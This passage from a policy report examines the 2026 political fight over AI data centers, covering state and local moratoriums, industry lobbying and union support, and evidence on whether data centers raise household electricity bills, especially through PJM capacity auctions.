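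The White House attacked Hochul's order as an attempt to "stifle innovation" and weaken the United States against China. Less than three weeks later, on 3 August, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main grid until officials had audited the projects waiting to join. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called Abbott's decision a "striking reversal".

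Abbott's pause has large gaps. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that developers can avoid it by building their own power plants and that it doesn't cover El Paso, which is on a different grid. The pause is also an audit of electricity demand, whereas Gonzalez wanted a longer halt. But anyone who thinks a statewide halt is wrong in principle would have to object to both the pause and the longer halt.

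### Conservative places that want more than Humans First does

Hernando County, Florida, is the clearest case of a local group going further than the national one. The county commission had removed any immediate threat by approving a one-year moratorium in June, but the protesters in Spring Hill wanted a permanent ban. Carol, a 71-year-old protester looking after a table with flyers and a petition, told The Verge, "We are going to fight, fight, fight."

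Florida had also passed a law that stops utilities from charging ordinary customers for data center costs and preserves local governments' power to reject projects, according to Weisberger. The Spring Hill protesters therefore already had much of what Humans First demands, but they still wanted a ban.

A moratorium usually gives officials time to write the rules under which they will later approve data centers. That is a success for people who want good rules, but a delay, and possibly a bad sign, for those who want no data center at all.

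Other rural counties in Republican states have also stopped approvals. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year moratorium in May after hours of testimony from residents. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said that developers had found a "sweet spot" in a state with few regulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Cass County, Nebraska, adopted a 12-month halt. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer there, told Fortune (2026) that with so much ground "getting gobbled up every year, our food source is in trouble."

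Heatmap's polling found rural voters almost 10 points more likely than urban and suburban voters to support a moratorium. In November, voters in seven Maine communities approved moratoriums with an average of 74% of the vote, while four blanket bans elsewhere averaged 78%, by Lundry's count. These places don't represent the country, because opponents there had already got a measure onto the ballot. But the results suggest that the difference between a pause and a ban, which matters a great deal to national organizations, matters less to voters facing a local decision.

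The moratorium therefore divides national groups more clearly than it divides voters. Kremer opposes measures like New York's and Food & Water Watch campaigns for them, but narrow majorities of Republicans in Wisconsin and Oregon agreed with Food & Water Watch. Progressives also disagree among themselves, as Hochul and Gonzalez showed.

### A shared target, and how much shared policy?

Left and right describe much of the problem in the same way. Loren Smith, a 72-year-old Republican in South Bend, Indiana, complained to Reuters in June that politicians were "very secretive" about the tax breaks they were offering, a complaint similar to Jordan and Armas's. In ARI's poll, 77% of voters were concerned about deals made without public input, and the same share were concerned about higher bills.

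Progressive and conservative opponents differ most over why the technology is dangerous. Climate change is central for many progressives, but Humans First rarely mentions it. Some conservatives fear Chinese infiltration. Both sides object to surveillance, but not always to the same uses of it. Jordan and Armas object to technology that immigration officers use to deport people, while many Trump supporters want those deportations. The two sides still agree enough to cooperate on some legislation. Axios reported that Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia had joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data.

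The alliance's main weakness is a lack of trust. Progressives distrust Kremer because of 6 January, while conservative outlets accuse Humans First of being a front for the left. The group is loyal to Trump, but an unnamed source told Axios that nobody in it had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". A poll by the Rainey Center, a policy research group, found voters evenly split on which party they trusted to handle data centers, with 38% choosing each.

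Voters broadly agree on a few policies. In ARI's poll, 80% wanted public disclosure of the deals that data centers make with communities, and 78% wanted companies to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Those numbers would be hard to reach without many voters from both parties. It is less clear whether voters agree on who should impose the rules. The Rainey Center found that 61% wanted Congress to turn the companies' voluntary pledge on electricity costs into binding law, but Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in June that voters did not want Congress involved. The results can differ because Rasmussen offered state and local governments as the alternative (*Questions*, 2026).

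The hardest question for the alliance is whether a data center that met all the agreed terms should go ahead. When ARI asked about one that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own infrastructure and went through a public review, 58% would let it proceed and 24% would stop it. Kremer's stated position puts her with the 58%. The protesters in Spring Hill belong with the 24%. So do progressives who want to slow AI itself, whereas 55% of MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation.

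These groups share a target and a short list of conditions, but they disagree about what should happen once a company meets those conditions. A temporary halt lets them put off that argument, which helps explain its popularity across these groups. Hernando County's moratorium is due to expire in June 2027 and New York's in July.

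## The case for building data centers

Most supporters of the build-out agree with the protesters that data centers should cover their own costs, and many say that they already do. Responding to the July protests, Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told Reuters that companies were working with residents so that data centers would "strengthen, not strain" the places around them. In a longer statement quoted in CoStar News' *Data center opponents say protests signal growing political significance* (2026), he said that companies were investing in power plants and transmission lines "that benefit all users", using water responsibly and generating tax revenue that makes life more affordable.

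The investor Gavin Baker made a fuller case in a post on X that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to spread. According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), Baker argued that property taxes from data centers can outweigh the sales tax exemptions they receive, and that building them employs electricians, plumbers and welders. He pointed to large-load tariffs, which set special prices and contract terms for customers with very high electricity demand, as a way to protect other customers' bills. He argued that gas, renewables and batteries could supply the power for now, with solar and storage taking over later. He also wanted governments to require new projects to use closed-loop cooling or recycled water, a stricter rule on water than any Humans First has asked for.

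### Competition with China

The Trump administration's main argument is that the country with the best AI will have great economic and military advantages. On 23 July, five days after the protests, Trump said of AI, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period" (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*). Because training and running the best AI takes a huge amount of computing power, the administration argues, China may take the lead if Americans won't build the data centers.

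Republican governors repeated the argument that day. Jeff Landry of Louisiana said the winner would "absolutely control the levers of global power", and Brian Kemp of Georgia said the country couldn't afford to "hand China a victory", according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). Some Democrats agree, including Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." An opinion article in the Washington Examiner that quoted him said the US has 54% of the world's hyperscale data centers and warned that each month of delay pushes investment abroad.

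This is a good argument against a national halt, but a weak one against a single town's refusal, because a company that loses a rezoning vote can usually try another county. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by CoStar News expected opposition to raise costs, lengthen timelines and disperse projects "across the U.S." That would slow American companies down without sending their data centers to China. A national moratorium would prevent those companies from building anywhere in the country, but Kremer opposes one too.

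How much a delay matters also depends on how much computing power AI will need. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that demand for large data centers may decline, partly because Chinese labs such as Z.ai are making advanced models smaller and cheaper to run. The biggest companies are investing heavily on the assumption that demand won't decline. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centers in 2026, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026).

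### Tax revenue and union work

Trump said in August that if he were a mayor or a governor he would "absolutely want" a big data center, because the jobs and taxes were "enormous". Local business groups make similar arguments. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the chamber of commerce opposed a proposed moratorium, arguing that data centers bring "significant and stable tax revenues" and strengthen the property tax base, according to *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors fast adoption of new technology.

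The building trades unions may be the industry's most useful allies, because their members live in the towns where companies want to build. "They do create a hell of a lot of construction jobs," Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told the Associated Press (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). A union official in central Ohio estimated that data centers account for at least 40% of local members' working hours, and the share is at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington, DC, area. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had seen power plants close, took on no apprentices for four years but is now assembling a class of more than 200.

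Unions have lobbied for data centers as well as helping to build them. Levy reported that they worked against Maine's moratorium bill and against an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reported that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against construction bans. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defended working with the richest companies in the world by saying that without union support "the data centers would still be getting built". They probably would be if unions only refused to work on them, but it is less obvious that they would be under the moratoriums that unions have helped to defeat.

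Other unions oppose the expansion. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called the "unchecked explosion" of data centers a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. The split follows members' interests fairly closely, since electricians get work from data centers while nurses worry that hospitals will use AI to replace their judgment.

The building trades have stated conditions for their support. In January 2026 their umbrella organization endorsed a Senate bill with labor standards for data center projects, and its president, Sean McGarvey, said that good projects "reflect community input" (NABTU, 2026). In April the organization announced a labor agreement for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Michigan, the first under a national deal with the company. The campus is in Saline Township, a community of about 3,000 people whose officials had voted to reject it. The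 developers sued the township and obtained a settlement that let them build, according to Schneier on Security.

### Places that wanted a data center

Quincy, a small farming town in Washington State, is the supporters' favorite example. Data centers now make up more than half of its property tax base, according to Baker. That can mean better schools or lower taxes for everyone else, but it also leaves the town dependent on one industry.

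Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers but said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project that already had approval, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports what appears to be her case for the project: more than 800 construction jobs, 100 well-paid permanent jobs and substantial property taxes. A state senator defended another Maine project, which planned to generate its own power, because it would bring 100 long-term jobs to his district.

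At a January meeting in Hobart, Indiana, on an Amazon data center, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked the city council for being "the adults in the room." He said most of the people present didn't understand the tax structure.

These examples show why officials, employers and unions want data centers, but they are weaker evidence of what residents want. Levy found that union representatives are sometimes the only people who speak in favor at a packed meeting. Meetings may understate local support, because residents who would save a little on property tax have less reason to attend than those who would live beside the building. The 27% who told Gallup they were in favor must include many people who never go to a hearing. Still, voters in seven Maine communities approved moratoriums in November, so the governor's enthusiasm for one project evidently wasn't shared across the state.

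### Free-market conservatives

The New York Post writer who attended the Kenilworth protest in a Cato Institute jacket believes people greatly exaggerate the dangers of AI, according to The New Republic. The magazine linked to a June Post article that presents data centers as a scapegoat for fear of AI.

Jonah Goldberg, editor-in-chief of the conservative publication The Dispatch, took a similar view in The Fulcrum's *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers*. He wrote that a moral panic often takes a real concern and "turbocharges" it. His examples included a claim on Bannon's *War Room* that data centers resemble "neurons of the Antichrist" and a Kentucky farmer's fear that their vibrations raise stress hormones. Goldberg conceded that data centers use a lot of water, can raise electricity rates and are ugly. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that foreign governments might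 be stirring up the opposition.

Rich Lowry, another conservative columnist, objected when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez displayed two jars of brown water at a congressional hearing as evidence against a Meta data center in Georgia. Lowry (2026) replied in *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* that the problem affected four homes, not the whole county.

Whether the backlash is a panic depends more on how large the ordinary harms are than on the strangest claims about data centers. Residents who are wrong about vibrations may still be right about noise. The more careful free-market writers accept this. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) calls some of the resistance "plainly hostile to growth" but says residents are entitled to ask about noise, bills, tax abatements and the integrity of local decisions. It also acknowledges that secrecy has deepened public distrust.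 Lincicome (2026), in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is*, blames policy for the trouble and argues for reform.

### Whose liberty?

Free-market supporters of data centers, like the protest's organizers, appeal to liberty, but they use it to defend property rights. When commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, approved Kevin O'Leary's project in May, hundreds of locals opposed it and some chanted "shame". Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) reports that Commissioner Tyler Vincent answered that "everybody has property rights". Writing about Pennsylvania and other places, S.T. Karnick of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a "reflexive demand for control over other people's property" in the opposition and links it to the rise of democratic socialism.

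A more practical version of the argument is that data centers should face the same rules as other developments. In a letter opposing a moratorium in Fort Worth, Texas Policy Research argued that cities can already use planning and zoning rules against noise, traffic or heavy water use without suspending "the lawful use of private property". *Texas and Pennsylvania Data Center Limits Set a Troubling Precedent*, by an expert at the Cato Institute, criticized states for restricting data centers in ways that "do not apply to other development projects". If a factory and a data center make the same noise, it is hard to justify banning only one of them. The argument is less persuasive on electricity, because a data center can draw as much power as a small city and very few factories do.

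Supporters also argue that a local veto would hurt people outside the county. A data center's neighbors bear the noise, but the benefits of AI are spread over the whole country, so a council that counts only local costs will refuse too many projects. Morgan Stanley estimated that projects subject to delay made up $877 billion of the AI spending planned for 2026. That is more than the five biggest builders expected to spend on US data centers all year, so it is better read as the amount exposed to delay than as a loss. Outsiders can also lose when a council approves a project, as Kenilworth's neighbors in Union found.

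Supporters can argue that residents already consent by electing the officials who vote on rezoning. People don't generally expect a referendum on each warehouse, and a council can study a contract in more detail than most voters will. This reasonably describes how representative government works, except where officials have signed nondisclosure agreements.

The argument that elected officials are the proper means of consent is also hard to reconcile with the argument from property rights. If officials can consent for residents, Box Elder County's approval was legitimate, but so were Hernando County's moratorium and Saline Township's refusal. If the owner's right to build comes first, the township was wrong to refuse, and the officials' approval in Utah wasn't really what made the project there legitimate. Many supporters use whichever argument favors the data center. Some opponents are also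 inconsistent, praising local control but objecting when a council approves a project.

South Dakota's legislature came closest to a consistent position. It rejected a statewide moratorium and passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban data centers, requires projections of water use, and protects residential ratepayers.

### The industry's campaign

At the end of August 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash for advertising, research and "grassroots engagement", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It also planned a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose candidates.

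Kremer's critic Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. The PAC's backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Together they had given it at least $50 million, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

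This may not have been the same $50 million. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and doesn't have to name its donors. Federal records show only that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, so the source of most of its money isn't public.

The group's message has changed. *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (Newsio, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the group launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. By August 2026, it was saying that data centers "must benefit communities first" and citing Texas as a model, although Governor Abbott had just paused new grid approvals there. The group was presumably responding to polls. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs in general as changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

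The Data Center Coalition has run a separate campaign since 2024 through America Connects, whose chapters in eight states have names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, reports that their advertisements in five of those states had drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube by September. North Carolina Connects also spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 television advertisements in about a month, according to federal records cited in OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026).

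The advertisements say that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that often criticizes industry, told Moore that in most cases before regulators, data centers were not covering the cost of new power plants.

### What supporters offer in return

Bair advises communities to stop giving "just a blunt 'no'" and ask for what they need, such as changes to the plans or millions of dollars for schools. "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get," he told Levy. A town can write what the company promises into a development agreement that a court will enforce. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* urges officials to rethink the standard siting deal so that host communities gain more from the AI industry than the data center itself.

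The offer on secrecy is much more limited. Lee Zeldin, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency, said in July that communities welcoming data centers "deserve every fact in front of them". The agency's main contribution is an online map that shows which government body issues each environmental permit in a given area (EPA, 2026). The map helps residents who already know about a project, but it doesn't reveal who the developer is.

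The administration addresses power costs through the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Companies that sign it agree to cover new power and grid upgrades, and to pay for power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use it. Otherwise, if a utility built a plant for a data center that then closed or never opened, its other customers could have to cover the cost. The companies also agree to hire and train local workers and to help the grid in emergencies, lending their backup generation where possible.

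The seven big technology companies signed the pledge on 4 March. On 23 July, Trump added 23 governors and 187 utilities and data center developers, including Duke Energy, Equinix and Digital Realty, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*. All the governors were Republicans. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House hadn't approached them. The administration said the pledge now covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and Trump promised that bills would "actually come down".

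The federal data center pledge is not legally binding. It contains no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and the governors promised to act only "to the greatest extent possible". It also doesn't mention nondisclosure agreements. North Carolina's governor and attorney general, both Democrats, responded by asking Duke Energy to turn its promise into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*).

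Some supporters of data centers have resisted binding versions of the pledge. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak that signatories were opposing state bills to "force them to deliver on their promises". In Illinois, building trades unions worked against proposed standards that included a requirement for data centers to supply their own energy, which is close to what the pledge asks.

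The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Google and Microsoft backed, passed a House committee 52 to 0 in July. The committee's version would make state regulators consider a way to charge data centers for their costs, but wouldn't make them adopt one, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). The full House passed the bill on 16 September. In Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026), analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states.

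That change is the spread of large-load tariffs, which do bind the customer once regulators approve them. When endorsing the pledge, the chief executive of the utility company PPL said that its utilities already had "enforceable tariffs". Oklahoma Gas & Electric cited a tariff that it had only proposed. In November, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that serves 10 million people, announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under a new large-load tariff, according to Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026).

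By late 2026, companies and utilities had delivered contracts and tariffs in some places, but the national guarantee remained a promise. Even a company that means to keep that promise may have trouble working out what it owes. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) explained how a deal between Google and the utility AES Indiana raised this problem in November. Engineers can fairly easily trace a new local substation to the data center that needs it, but an upgrade to the regional grid serves many customers in several states, and regulators have to decide how much of the cost to charge to each.

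## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Up to 2024, data centers don't seem to have raised household electricity prices in the United States as a whole. Since June 2025, they probably have in much of the area served by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Elsewhere, their effect depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the costs.

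This matters for the organizers' reply to landowners who want to sell.

### How the cost reaches a bill

In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in a wholesale market. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, explains how such a market sets its price. Power plants offer electricity, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all the electricity sold. A data center that runs day and night forces the operator to accept more expensive offers, which raises the price for every buyer.

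Some grid operators also pay power plants to be available in a future year. They buy this availability, called capacity, at auction, using a forecast of demand. A data center that has not been built yet can therefore raise the price of capacity.

The cost of new plants, substations and power lines reaches household bills more slowly. A regulated utility adds this cost to its rate base, the value of its equipment after depreciation. It may then charge customers for its running costs plus a return on the rate base, at a percentage the state regulator approves. Utilities earn more when they build more, so they have a reason to welcome data centers and believe optimistic forecasts about them.

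The regulator then divides the total among households, businesses and industry in a proceeding called a rate case. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize critics' argument that a data center may pay for the substation beside it but not for the larger upgrades farther away. The utility can classify those upgrades as reliability projects that benefit everyone and charge all its customers for them. One analysis in the review found that ratepayers in seven PJM states bore $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centers. Many data centers also have special contracts, often at a discount. Nondisclosure agreements keep the terms secret, so consumer advocates can't check whether the price covers the cost.

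All of this pushes bills up. But a data center also buys a lot of electricity, and poles and wires cost about the same however much power they carry. A utility that sells more electricity can spread those costs over more units and charge less for each one.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so its average price is $100 per MWh. One MWh is 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit used on household bills. A household that uses 10.8 MWh a year pays $1,080. Then a data center connects and buys another 2 million MWh a year at the same average price as everyone else.

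| Yearly cost the data center adds | New total cost | New average price | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $1,150 million | about $96 per MWh | $1,035 ($45 less) |
| $200 million | $1,200 million | $100 per MWh | $1,080 (no change) |
| $300 million | $1,300 million | about $108 per MWh | $1,170 ($90 more) |

The break-even point is $200 million because that is $100 per MWh the data center buys, the same as the old average. In the most expensive case, the data center costs $150 per MWh to serve but pays only about $108, and the other customers pay the remaining $83 million.

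Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive much the same rule for a real grid. Additional demand lowers average prices when supplying it costs less than the current average, as long as the industry is free to build new plants. They expect this was true almost everywhere in the years they studied, which end in 2024.

Data centers are most likely to lower household bills where the grid has a lot of idle capacity. The California utility PG&E uses only 45% of its grid's capacity, according to a study that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite, and each additional 1,000 MW of data centers could cut its household bills by 1% to 2% if the data centers pay for their own connections.

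### What a large-load tariff changes

If a large-load tariff made the data center pay the full $300 million in the case above, the household's bill would return to $1,080. If the data center also paid $20 million toward the utility's older costs, the bill would fall to about $1,058.

A company can keep a pledge to cover its data center's costs, such as the one the White House promotes, without lowering anyone else's bill. In the $150 million case, the data center pays about $192 million at the ordinary price, and the extra $42 million lowers other customers' bills. A tariff that charged it only $150 million would eliminate that saving.

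Contract terms matter most when a data center never opens. Suppose a utility builds plants and lines that cost $200 million a year, and then the developer cancels. The remaining customers owe $1,200 million for 10 million MWh, and the household pays $216 more a year. A minimum bill, which the developer owes whether or not it uses the power, can prevent most of this increase. If it covered 80% of the $200 million, the household would pay about $43 more a year.

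Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers, according to Watten and colleagues. Delaware has also paused new connections above 25 MW while it develops a tariff. An Oregon law requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries.

A utility's tariff also can't stop data centers from raising the market price of power. Suppose the utility buys 5 million MWh for its existing customers on the wholesale market, and new data centers raise the price by $10 per MWh. Those customers owe another $50 million, which adds $54 to the household's bill, even if the tariff recovers everything the utility spent on the data centers.

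### Prices up to 2024

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, compared electricity demand and prices by state from 2019 to 2024. Prices generally rose less in states where demand grew faster, and in some of those states they fell after adjusting for inflation. Utilities were mostly spending on replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, and those in states with growing demand could spread the cost over more sales.

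Data centers use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, but its rates rose by about the average amount. California had the largest increase in household electricity prices but little data center growth relative to its demand. Wildfire costs now account for about 17% of what California's utilities collect from customers.

The pattern is only a correlation, and other explanations are plausible. Developers look for cheap power, so data centers would cluster in cheap states even if they raised prices there. High prices can also drive customers away, so slow growth could be a result of expensive electricity. Ryan Wiser, who worked on the laboratory's research, subtitled his presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) "It could go either way: it's not preordained!"

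Watten and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. The team needed something that attracts data centers to a state but has no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in a 1947 federal plan, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which usually follow highways. They compared states within the same region from 2015 to 2024, adjusting for population and economic output.

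Their main estimate is that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by 3.5% (95% confidence interval: 1.4% to 12.1%). The estimated effect was about half as large for 2019–2024 alone. It was close to zero when they compared each state with itself over time, without using the highways.

This is good evidence that data centers did not cause a large national price increase in those years, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices. A state's mileage in a 1947 plan never changes, so the highway method can't compare a state before and after its data centers arrived. States with more planned mileage may also have cheap power for reasons other than population and output. The statistical link between highways and data centers was also weaker than economists usually want, though the researchers used a test designed for that problem.

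Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found that retail rates rose slightly on average in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived. The E3 report also identifies the PJM region as an exception to the Berkeley laboratory's results.

National prices have since started to rise faster than inflation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data through 2025. According to Utility Dive (2026), the average price rose 2.6% after inflation between 2024 and 2025, and is now 3% higher than in 2019. Nearly all of the six-year increase therefore came in the last year. Prices in Virginia and Texas, which had been falling after inflation, also rose in 2025.

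Residential electricity rates have risen 33% since 2019, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones. This gap is consistent with regulators shifting costs onto households, but it could also reflect utilities' heavy spending on local poles and wires, which homes depend on more than large factories do.

### Capacity costs in the PJM region

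The best evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. The price for the year beginning 1 June 2025 was more than nine times the previous year's, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year beginning 1 June | Price per MW per day | Total for the auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
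| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A cap held down the last three prices. Without it, the price in the most recent auction, in July 2026, would have been $554.72 and the total about $29.7 billion, Power Magazine reported. The cap applies for one more auction year.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers. Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centers, or 38.2%, and $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46.2%.

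These percentages are shares of the capacity charge, which is only one part of a bill. Utility Dive (2026) reported that, according to the monitor, data centers accounted for 9% of the wholesale cost of power in PJM from January to July 2026, or $10.48 per MWh. At that rate, a household using 10.8 MWh would pay about $113 a year if its supplier passed the cost on evenly.

Some households pay less. PJM points out that utilities with their own power plants or long-term contracts aren't fully exposed to the auction price. But the $10.48 covers only capacity, not any effect on energy prices or transmission.

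Capacity also became expensive for reasons other than data centers. Subtracting the monitor's $29.4 billion from Utility Dive's total of $63.6 billion for the four auctions leaves $34.2 billion, or about $8.6 billion a year, which is still nearly four times the cost for the year beginning in June 2024. PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants during this period, and old plants have been closing faster than developers have replaced them. When the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission introduced a September 2026 study it had commissioned from Synapse Energy Economics, it blamed rising prices on the combination of rapid demand growth, plant closures and slow construction.

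Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Industrial Info Resources that the $6.3 billion was "a cost being imposed on all customers" and that data centers weren't paying it themselves. The second claim is slightly overstated, because data centers on the grid also pay for capacity. But other customers use most of the region's electricity, so they pay most of the increase.

Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that developers had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If many of those projects fall through, households will have paid higher prices because of a wrong forecast.

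High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring the price down, but so far they have attracted few. The July auction bought only about 525 MW from new and upgraded plants, leaving PJM 6,831 MW short of what it considers necessary for reliable service. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030. It concludes that obstacles outside the market are keeping developers from building fast enough. Until that changes, the higher price mostly goes to the owners of existing plants.

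Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction and make them buy capacity in a separate one. This would address the part of the problem that a utility's large-load tariff can't. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent ratepayers in several states, support the proposal. They also object to a plan that could charge suppliers with no data center customers for shortages that data centers cause.

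Regulators haven't settled the question. In September 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved only part of PJM's plan to buy backstop power supplies because of concerns over who would pay (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor were asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

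### A forecast for Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so a shortage there raises the wholesale price of energy. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of 371 announced data centers that would together draw 38,900 MW by 2030. Their model allowed for new power plants and transmission lines to meet the demand.

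In the model's main case, which uses weather from 2023, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, or about $89 for a household that uses 5.4 MWh in those six months. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%. With weather from 2019 to 2022, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

Developers often announce more than they build, but the effect on wholesale prices doesn't shrink in proportion. The wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents with a quarter of the announced demand and 1.12 cents with all of that demand.

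The total increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed gas plants beside the data centers. This would help ratepayers, but people living nearby would get a power plant as well as a data center. The increase rose to 1.87 cents when Zhou and colleagues excluded data centers from the customers who share transmission costs, so the regulator's choice about who pays also noticeably affects bills.

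### Why the findings differ

Watten and colleagues' result differs from the monitor's mainly because their data end in December 2024, five months before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect, so both can be correct. They warn that the effect could reverse if the industry can't build fast enough, and they list a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar equipment and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. Each of these makes it more likely that serving new demand will cost more than the old average.

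The market's design also matters. Where a utility owns its plants, customers pay what those plants cost, so a new plant adds only its own cost. In a PJM auction, a shortage raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including from decades-old plants, so a fairly small gap between supply and demand can be very expensive.

The studies also measure different things. Watten and colleagues look at the whole price a household pays, including any saving from spreading the cost of wires over more electricity sales. The monitor's $10.48 covers only capacity and doesn't subtract that saving, so the net increase may be smaller.

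The saving and the cost also go to different people. A data center in Virginia helps pay for the local utility's wires, which saves that utility's other customers money. But it raises the capacity price across PJM, including in New Jersey, where households get none of that saving. For some Virginia households, the saving may roughly offset the higher capacity price, while many New Jersey households almost certainly pay more.

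### What would settle it for one town

The most useful evidence would be two forecasts from the town's utility, one with the data center and one without. Each should give the utility's yearly costs, its sales and what each group of customers would pay. A regulator can ask for these in a rate case, and residents or a state consumer advocate can challenge the assumptions. As in the invented example, the test is how much the data center adds to costs and how much of that it pays.

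The contract or tariff should state who pays for upgrades beyond the nearest substation, how long the company must stay, and what it owes if it uses less power than planned or leaves early. If an NDA covers the contract, nobody outside the utility and the regulator can tell whether it protects other customers.

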